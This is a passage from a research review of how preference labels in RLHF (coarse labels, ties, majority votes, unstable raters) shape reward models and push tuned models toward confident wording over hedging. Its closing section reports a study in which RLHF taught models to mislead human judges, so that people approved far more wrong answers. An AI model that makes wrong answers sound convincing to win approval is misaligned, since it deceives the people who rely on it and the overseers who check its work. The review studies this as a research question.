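The Bradley–Terry model can't represent these differences because it uses a single number for each pair, the reward gap, to represent both how much better a response is and how often people will choose it. Accurate probabilities would give the spelling-mistake pair a wide gap, since nearly everyone picks the clean version. Tuning would then strongly reward a trivial improvement. A rater who marked "slightly better" because the mistake was trivial would narrow the gap, which would help tuning but make the gap a worse estimate of how people choose.

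Most scales do not specify whether a rating records the rater's confidence or the size of the difference between responses. Stiennon and colleagues asked about confidence, while the wording of the WebGPT and Llama options suggests the size of the difference. Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle of their scale as covering both raters who find the responses "approximately equal" and raters who are unsure. A tie in the InstructGPT materials could also mean either of these. The ranking form encouraged ties for responses of similar quality, but the instructions for the final evaluations also called for a tie when raters couldn't tell which of two flawed responses would do more harm. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of ties, which Chen and colleagues adapt, a tie means that there is a real difference but it is too small for the judge to perceive.

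Liu and colleagues propose defining each label as a percentage in the guidelines given to raters. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population thinks the response is better. The labels on a five-step scale would stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and developers could use these numbers directly in the loss. No rater knows the true percentage, but the proposal only requires the average label to match it. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

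The definition is clear but has two weaknesses. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that raters may share, such as a liking for confident prose. The definition is also based on opinion, which works much better for judging the reply to the grieving user than for judging the date of a book.

The ambiguity matters most when the responses differ in tone. If a rater marks the plain answer about Euclid "slightly better" than the hedged one, the label doesn't record whether she saw directness as a small advantage, didn't know the date, or expected others to value the caution.

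### Labels with no settled preference behind them

All three meanings assume that the rater has a preference of some kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, often giving a different answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable ratings into four types:

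- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference at all.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever happens to stand out.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task or a response the rater didn't read.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's actual values or tastes, though she may not have fully settled it.

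One proposed way to tell which type a rating belongs to is to check whether it stays the same when it should. Developers can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare her answers on different items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs in which someone had scored nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of these pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so in the others the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. The researchers narrowed these down to 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts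 and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The scores in these cases were clearly unstable, but the categories are less certain, because the researchers inferred them from the content of each exchange and could not observe what the raters were thinking.

The rewording check used PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. It contained three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

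Such differences don't always affect the average. For a pair of questions about security research, 22% of raters scored the two questions more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording changed the average as well as individual scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of her scores. They split the raters at the median and simulated votes by repeatedly drawing five people. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which explains why verdicts changed.

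This measure can count careful raters as less consistent, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores everything about self-harm near 100 will count as more consistent than one who separates mild prompts from severe ones. That could account for some of the 13 points. The simulation also changed the verdict on 11 prompts when only the *inconsistent* half voted, compared with 17 when only the consistent half did. The result is good evidence that a majority label from five people depends heavily on who they are, but weaker evidence that the removed raters had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

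### Would the same checks work on pairs?

PRISM and PluriHarms scores are ratings of single items, whereas most preference labels compare two responses. Comparisons may be more stable, because a rater in a generous mood might score both responses higher and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be fairly stable when one response is clearly better.

For choices between two responses, they propose measuring how often a rater makes the same choice when she sees a pair again. Agreement near 50% is what coin-flipping would produce, so they take it as a sign of non-attitudes. But slight preferences produce almost the same figure. If a rater chooses response A with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance that two choices match is

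$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A rater who prefers one response 90% of the time will make the same choice on two independent showings 82% of the time. This agreement rate falls to 62.5% for a 75% preference and 52% for a 60% preference, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but with 20 repeats the standard error of the agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, too large to tell 52% from 50%. Doing that reliably would take about 2,500 repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a steady 75% preference is real and can be worth training on, but a filter based on repeated choices could easily remove weaker ones. It would then discard much the same information as dropping slight preferences does.

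Repeated pairs are more useful for finding careless raters, provided one response is plainly better, so that an attentive person should choose it both times. Reversing the order of a pair also works well, since a rater who always picks the left response will contradict herself. Neither check can detect raters who consistently apply different standards. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test and still disagree.

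Few existing datasets allow even these checks. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that the data available to researchers typically include the prompt, the responses, the label and often the time, but do not reliably identify the rater. Without knowing who gave each label, nobody can tell whether two conflicting labels came from one wavering person or from two people who disagree. The basic check is cheap to add when collecting new data. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

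## When do coarse labels distort training, and when do they only add noise?

Two-way labels discard the gradation in raters' judgements. If they are still right on average, a reward model learns the same reward gaps from them as it would from graded labels, but training needs more two-way labels. Whether they are right on average depends on what raters do when they are unsure and on how developers combine their answers.

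Suppose a model answers many questions roughly as hard as the one about Euclid and gets 70% of them right. Each answer comes in a confident wording and a hedged wording. A rater who can look up the facts prefers the confident wording when the answer is right and the hedged wording when it is wrong. The reward model can't look anything up, and nothing in the text distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so it can learn only that the confident wording wins 70% of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

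Two-way labels from this rater are enough to teach the model the 70% figure, because it comes from the mix of labels across many pairs. Graded labels would add nothing, since she has no doubt about any single pair.

### Labels that are right on average

Liu and colleagues give a general condition for this. Write each label as a number $Z$ from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the first response is better, 0 that the second is better, and 0.5 that they tie. The condition is

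$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

For any pair, the average label must equal the share of people who would prefer the first response. The same applies to groups of pairs that the reward model can't tell apart, as in the example.

The proof is short. If the reward model gives the first response a probability $q$ of winning, the log loss for a label $Z$ is

$$-Z \log q - (1-Z)\log(1-q)$$

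$Z$ appears only as a multiplier, so averaging the loss over many labels gives the same expression with $Z$ replaced by its average. Two rating scales with the same average label therefore have the same expected loss for every reward model, and the same reward model minimizes both. In the example, that model has $q = 0.7$. The result also applies to DPO, which uses the same loss.

The scales differ in how widely single labels scatter around the average. Here are ways in which labels on three scales could average 70%:

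| Scale | Labels | Variance of one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 70% are 1, 30% are 0 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 40% are 1, 60% are 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 80% are 0.75, 20% are 0.5 | 0.01 |

To estimate the 70% equally precisely, developers would need 3.5 times as many two-way labels as three-way labels, and 21 times as many as five-way labels. The five-way scale is especially precise here because 70% is close to one of its steps. Liu and colleagues also prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Developers can't use this result to predict how large the benefit will be, because Rademacher complexity enters only an upper bound on how much worse a model does on new pairs than on its training pairs.

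To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs. They converted a much larger reward model's score differences into probabilities. Some training runs used these probabilities as labels. The others used labels drawn at random from scales with five, three or two values, arranged so that the average label for each pair equalled the exact probability. They measured how often the small models ranked pairs correctly on held-out data from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

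| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five values | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three values | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Two values | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Two-way labels lowered accuracy on unfamiliar pairs by around five points, and adding a tie option recovered at least two-thirds of that drop. The probabilities barely got worse. The Llama model's loss, measured against the exact probabilities, rose only from 0.571 to 0.574, and repeated runs varied by about 0.002. The theory predicts this if coarse labels add noise but no bias.

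However, the simulated raters were built to meet the condition, so the experiment can't show whether real raters do. Liu and colleagues also chose how much doubt to put in the labels. The large reward model was nearly certain about most pairs, but two datasets of actual ratings contain many slight preferences, so they divided the model's score differences by 20/3 to make preferences of 60–70% the most common. With less doubt in the labels, the two-way scale would have lost less.

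The equal-loss result also describes what happens with unlimited data. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model's error shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, even if each response appears in only one, provided that preferences vary smoothly with the numerical representation of the text. But the guaranteed rate is extremely slow for representations with thousands of dimensions, like those in language models. With limited data, a large network can memorize labels. If it memorizes a graded label of 70%, it learns a reward gap of 0.85 between the two responses, but if it memorizes a two-way label, the gap has no upper limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. So labels that are right on average can still produce an overconfident reward model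 if training goes on too long.

### Raters who share the same doubt

Now suppose the rater can't look anything up. She knows from experience that answers like these are right about 70% of the time, so she thinks the confident wording has a 70% chance of being the better one. The form asks only which response is better, so she sensibly picks the confident wording. She and every other rater do the same for each such pair, so the average label is 1 instead of 0.7, and the reward gap grows for as long as training continues.

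To meet the condition, she would have to pick the hedged wording on a random 30% of pairs. That would be an odd way to choose which wording is better, though raters whose memory or attention fluctuates may do something like it by accident.

Two-way labels therefore preserve disagreement between raters but lose doubt that raters share. If 70% of raters firmly prefer the confident wording and 30% firmly prefer the hedged one, picking raters at random gives the right average, as in Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model. If every rater is 70% sure that the confident wording is better, the labels are unanimous and identical to those from raters who were certain. Developers can't easily tell shared doubt from certainty afterwards. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that when raters differ, the underlying spread of preferences can't be determined from pairwise choices alone.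 Recovering it takes rankings of three or more responses.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to show what such labels do to a reward model. They trained on 32,768 pairs and varied how many were ties. In their three-way scheme, each pair was labelled either a tie or a win for the response that the large reward model favoured, never a win for the other. When they left out the ties, every remaining label was therefore a win for the likelier side. The models still ranked 92% (Llama) and 94% (Gemma) of held-out pairs correctly, but their losses were 1.04 and 6.48. A model that gave every pair 50% would have scored 0.69, so the probabilities must have been far too confident, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose by about one point and the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Since 0.33 is lower than the loss with exact labels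 in the first experiment, losses probably aren't comparable between the two experiments.

Like any inflated gap, this one favours whichever wording usually wins. Capable models are presumably right more often than not on most questions, so the gap would push them overall toward sounding sure, even if raters had no dislike of hedging.

### Majority votes

Taking a majority vote has a milder version of this effect. Suppose five raters each go by their own memory of the facts, and each independently picks the confident wording with probability 0.7. Training on all their labels would give the right gap of 0.85. If developers keep only the majority's choice, the confident wording wins with probability

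$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84$$

and the gap rises to about 1.64. It would be 1.29 with three raters and 2.21 with nine. But if all five raters look up the answer, they agree on every pair, and the vote leaves the 70% unchanged. Voting exaggerates a preference only when raters' judgements vary independently.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analysed this for simple classifiers trained on labels from several people. In its model, training on every label recovers the right probabilities, while training on majority votes inflates the scale of the classifier's scores roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labellers. On real data, too, classifiers trained on majority votes were miscalibrated. In the paper's theory, however, majority voting has an advantage when the assumed link between scores and choices is wrong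 or differs between labellers, because extra labellers still improve a majority-vote classifier's decisions but do little for one trained on all the labels.

As Coyne's distinction implies, the exaggeration matters more when raters report a preference than when they judge a fact. If each of five raters independently gets a fact right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) finds that majority voting tends to be underconfident, while more elaborate methods of combining labels are overconfident. Majority voting is probably underconfident because a 70% vote share understates the chance that the majority is right.

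Checking a model against majority votes can also hide the problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a question on which people split 62%, 25% and 13% among three options. A model that gives the leading option 62% matches them perfectly, yet the standard ECE counts it as underconfident because the majority label treats that option as correct. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) tested BERT-large, an older language model, on a dataset where many people judged how two sentences relate. Adjusting the model's confidence to fit majority labels gave a Brier score of 0.318 against the full spread of human answers. Adjusting it to fit the spread itself improved the score to 0.265. Both papers are about classification, but a developer who tests a reward model only against majority votes faces the same difficulty.

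### Disagreement in real preference data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested majority votes on preference data, using individual ratings from two datasets that had previously been public only in combined form. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

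They then read samples of these pairs to work out why people disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request that each response read differently | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
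| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of this is preference uncertainty, unrelated to whether an answer is true. Only the errors clearly involve answer uncertainty, since raters may miss a mistake or weigh it differently. None of the ten causes that Zhang and colleagues list is about how sure a response sounds, though tone might have played a part in pairs they attributed to another cause.

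For each dataset, they trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on majority votes and another on every individual rater's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher in held-out pairs.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
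| Raters diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Most raters marked a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

Training on majority votes made the reward models more decisive, as the calculation with five raters would suggest. On MultiPref, the overall averages correspond to a reward gap of 0.61 with all labels and 1.16 with majority votes, nearly twice as large. On HelpSteer2, the gap grew by only about a quarter.

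Training on every rater's label made the models less extreme on average, but it did not teach them to predict which new pairs people would disagree about. On MultiPref, the model gave its favoured response a probability of about two-thirds whether raters agreed or diverged. That may be reasonable for a split pair, but it is much too low for one where nobody opposed the majority. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small reward gaps could identify the diverging pairs. The MultiPref models scored 0.46 when trained on majority votes and 0.44 when trained on all labels, where 0.5 is chance.

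This may be partly because 10,000 pairs are few for learning such fine distinctions from two-way labels, and partly because a single score per response is limiting. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues designed to predict a spread of ratings did better, with scores between 0.58 and 0.65, so the text does contain some information about disagreement. Majority voting did not obviously reduce accuracy. The MultiPref model trained on majority votes matched individual raters' choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the one trained on all labels.

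Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem either. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner about as often when raters' preferences diverged (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

### Leaving out the tie option

Coarse labels can also make reward gaps too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse what happens when raters who see no real difference have to pick a winner anyway. They use Rao and Kupper's model of ties, in which the probability that a rater declares A the winner is

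$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta\, e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A larger $\theta$ means more ties, and $\theta = 1$ gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If raters choose at random when they would otherwise call a tie, their choices pull the win rate toward 50%. The learned gap is then smaller than the true gap by up to $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$.

Suppose the true gap between the confident and hedged wordings is 0.85 and $\theta$ is 3, the value Chen and colleagues use because it makes evenly matched responses tie half the time. Raters who could declare ties would prefer the confident wording in 43.75% of cases, prefer the hedged wording in 12.5%, and declare a tie in the remaining 43.75%. The gap that a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these labels depends on how the ties enter the data.

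| Treatment of ties | Average label for the confident wording | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| No tie option, and undecided raters choose at random | 66% | 0.65 |
| Raters mark ties, and developers label them 50% | 66% | 0.65 |
| Raters mark ties, and developers drop them | 78% | 1.25 |
| No tie option, and undecided raters all choose the confident wording | 87.5% | 1.95 |

The same opinions can therefore produce a gap that is too small or more than twice as large as it should be. Liu, Ge and Zhu's result depends on undecided raters choosing at random. In this example, if they picked the confident wording more than 60% of the time, the learned gap would be too large instead of too small. So it matters whether raters who can't judge an answer's accuracy default to the more confident wording.

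Whether 0.65 is a mistake is also debatable, because it correctly predicts what raters do when forced to choose. It is too small only as a measure of underlying preference strength in Rao and Kupper's model.

There is only modest evidence that correcting for the shortfall helps. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties. Their correction to DPO raised a very small model's accuracy in predicting held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. When they used it to tune a larger model, two AI judges preferred that model's responses to those of standard DPO in 56% and 54% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. The same two AI systems disagreed about what counts as a tie, with one marking 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties and the other 3,553. Better responses also don't show that the model's confidence became more accurate.

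### Optimization sharpens even accurate labels

As in the Euclid example, a small $\beta$ can make the tuned model use the confident wording far more often than the labels justify, even if the reward model has learned the correct gap of 0.85. Chen and colleagues give the tuned model's odds in terms of the true preference probability $p$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{confident})}{\pi^*(\text{hedged})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{confident})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hedged})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

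A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power. If the starting model was equally likely to use either wording, the share of confident wordings after tuning is as follows:

| Labels | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| Majority of five | 1.64 | 84% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| Likelier side only | No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

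Low values of $\beta$ are common. Liu, Ge and Zhu follow earlier work in using 0.1 for DPO, though Chen and colleagues used 0.7 in one of their translation experiments. The formula describes the end point of training, which developers may not reach, but it suggests that $\beta$ can matter more than whether developers use single labels or majority votes.

At $\beta = 0.1$, answers with a 60% chance of being right nearly always get the confident wording, and answers with a 40% chance nearly always get the hedged one. The model would express only two levels of confidence even though the labels were accurate. At $\beta = 1$, it would choose the confident wording for a random 70% of these answers, which also wouldn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

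Majority voting has nearly the same effect as lowering $\beta$. For true preferences between 60% and 90%, a vote among five raters multiplies the gap in scores by 1.9 to 2.2, so a developer who adjusts $\beta$ until the output looks reasonable may largely cancel the effect without knowing it. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't work when raters report only which response is more likely to be preferred, because preferences of 60% and 99% are both recorded as certain wins. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations that RLHF relies on, one of which is that scores can replace pairwise preferences. This approximation fails when labels are unanimous, because no finite difference in scores can represent a 100% preference.

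Sun and colleagues argue that the size of reward gaps matters less than this suggests, because developers use a reward model to find the better responses, which only requires putting them in the right order. This holds when a developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but less so for tuning with a penalty, where the size of the gap determines how far the model moves from its starting point.

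Two-way labels can even rank the wordings in the wrong order, because they count wins without measuring how much each one matters. Suppose the rater who looks up the facts considers a confident error four times as bad as an unnecessary hedge. If seven of ten answers are right, the confident wording is better by one unit on each of those seven, and the hedged wording is better by four units on each of the other three. The hedged wording is ahead by 12 units to 7, but the labels favor the confident wording seven to three. These labels are right on average in Liu and colleagues' sense, but they train the model to use the confident wording for answers with a 50–80% chance of being right, where the hedge would serve this rater better.

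## Do raters mark down uncertain language?

The main alternative to the coarse-label hypothesis is that raters dislike hedging. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters penalize responses that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound knowledgeable about things they don't know. The argument is philosophical and includes no new data on what raters choose. Counts of actual choices suggest a much smaller effect than this argument implies.

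### What raters chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed counts in *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of models available in 2023. They sorted phrases about confidence into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". An answer with neither is a plain statement.

Nine models answered 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 different instructions, most of them requests to indicate how certain the model was. On average, 20% of answers contained strengtheners (expressions of certainty) and 14% contained weakeners (expressions of uncertainty). Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, but two of the smaller ones, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners.

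Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training to find out where the preference for strengtheners began. The base model and the version fine-tuned on instructions used more weakeners than strengtheners, but the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. They report the same reversal between Llama 2's base and tuned models, though that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning.

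They then looked for the cause in the preference labels of four open datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. These were not the labels used to train those models. The datasets were the WebGPT comparisons, the summary comparisons, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a synthetic dataset. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts.

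| Type of phrase | Share of chosen texts containing it | Share of rejected texts containing it | How often a text containing it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

When Zhou and colleagues compared the types of text directly, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. The overall rates support this less clearly, because texts with strengtheners lost almost as often as texts with weakeners.

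Counting phrases is also a crude test. A summary of a Reddit post might contain "not sure" because the poster wasn't sure. The counts don't control for accuracy, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were wrong.

A dislike of weakeners could still make a model sound very sure, because readers take a plain statement to be about as confident as one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about little-known capital cities with an AI agent. Players saw only the opening of the agent's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on strengthened openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and weakened ones 10%. Some phrases fell in between, such as "I believe it's" at 64%.

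### From a slight dislike to a firm rule

The OpenAssistant reward model penalized hedging far more heavily than we would expect from the counts. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capitals, with and without 30 phrases that models often use to express certainty or uncertainty. The average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers expressing certainty and −1.86 for answers expressing uncertainty.

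Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.9 between plain and weakened answers means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The table uses the earlier formula for the tuned model to show how different gaps would affect a model that began by hedging half its answers.

| Source of the reward gap | Gap in favour of plain answers | Hedged answers after tuning, β = 1 | Hedged answers after tuning, β = 0.1 |
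|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened texts win 47% of the time | 0.12 | 47% | 24% |
| Majority votes of five such raters | 0.22 | 45% | 10% |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 5.9 | 0.3% | Practically none |

The dislike visible in the counts could halve the amount of hedging if $\beta$ is small, but would have little effect at $\beta = 1$. The reward model's penalty would nearly eliminate hedging in either case. That penalty would also explain why Zhou and colleagues' models behaved differently depending on the instructions. At most 5% of answers contained a sign of certainty or doubt when the models got only the question, and 16% did when the instructions asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The rest were plain, the type with the highest score. When the instructions called for a sign of certainty, 65% of answers contained one, and models tended to use strengtheners, which score higher than weakeners.

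Part of the difference between the counts and the reward model may come from the test. Short answers about capitals are unlike most of the training data, and many of the weakeners were emphatic, such as "I'm not even sure, maybe it's". But raters could also consistently dislike hedging and still choose the hedged response 47% of the time. Suppose two responses are equally good apart from hedging in 6% of pairs, and raters always reject the hedged one in those pairs. If other differences decide the remaining 94% and the hedged response wins half of them, it wins 47% overall. A reward model that can recognize those other differences would learn that hedging always loses when everything else is equal.

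In this example, the raters' dislike of hedging determines the direction of the bias, and the coarse labels determine its size. Each rater may think the hedged response is only slightly worse. If raters could record that as a 55% preference for the plain response, the reward gap for tone would be 0.20. If all raters share the slight dislike and the label records only the winner, as in the WebGPT and summary datasets, the gap has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues' counts can't confirm that this happened, because they don't isolate pairs that differ only in tone.

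Graded labels would shrink the penalty in this case without removing it. With a gap of 0.20 and $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model would still give the plain answer 88% of the time.

### The same answer with different confidence

Researchers can isolate the effect of confidence by giving a reward model two copies of an answer that differ only in stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with RewardBench responses in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then ended one copy of each response with a random high score (7 to 10) and the other with a random low score (0 to 3).

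Leng and colleagues tested a reward model built on Llama 3 and a model tuned with DPO, which can also score responses. Both consistently scored the high-confidence copy of a response higher, whether the response was originally chosen or rejected. Length and correctness can't explain this preference, because the copies were identical apart from the confidence they expressed. When the researchers instead put low confidence on the chosen response and high confidence on the rejected one, the models ranked the rejected response first much more often than before.

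The result is weaker evidence about raters. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally lack responses with stated confidence scores, so raters probably didn't teach the bias directly. Reward models may have generalized from confident wording, or from texts in which a 9 out of 10 indicates quality. Leng and colleagues use these findings to design changes to RLHF that reward confidence more accurately.

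More recent reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones that ranked at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to questions about mathematics and general knowledge. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

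All five models significantly favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Hedging adds a few words, and some of the newer models penalize long answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected an earlier bias toward length. That may explain a little of the drop, but not Leng and colleagues' result, where both copies were about equally long.

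In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would give "high" the top score only when the answer is right. The correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for OpenAssistant's. So some newer models reward confidence more when the answer is right, though the link is weak.

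Fein and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The bias against hedging shrank, while average accuracy on a general preference benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The unchanged accuracy suggests that hedging was not a useful sign of a bad response, but this evidence is weak if few responses in the benchmark are hedged.

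### AI judges and human judges

Language models acting as judges can have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models, all now old. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and decided whether the response was correct. The researchers added strengtheners or weakeners to some copies of the responses without changing the answers. The table shows how often judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

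| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The effect was generally smaller in larger models, but GPT-4o was an exception in this test. It did better at choosing between a correct and an incorrect response, where hedging the correct one lowered its accuracy only from 93% to 88%.

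A penalty on hedging can also change which model seems better. Without weakeners, Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's responses over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's responses, the rate fell to 22.8%.

People who did the same correctness task showed almost no bias. Three judged 100 plain responses, three judged strengthened versions and three judged weakened versions, with accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points, about the size of the dislike in Zhou and colleagues' counts. The judges also had the reference answer and decided only whether the response was correct. Raters who can't check an answer may rely more on its tone, and raters asked which response is *better* may count hedging as a fault in itself. But if AI judges supply the preference labels,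 they could introduce a strong penalty where people would have applied little or none.

### Assertive answers seem more accurate

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone changes how many errors people notice. They used hidden instructions to make models sound either "cautious, defensive and uncertain" or authoritative. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

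The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The researchers think this is because cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether people rate a response highly because it sounds assertive or find it assertive because it is good. An earlier part of the study suggests that a general impression can affect unrelated judgements. When people saw a response paired with the wrong request, they marked it as less factual, even though they were told to judge factual accuracy independently of the request.

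RLHF might also teach models to make wrong answers more convincing, a separate problem from discouraging hedges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's outputs, although the model was barely more accurate.

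| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
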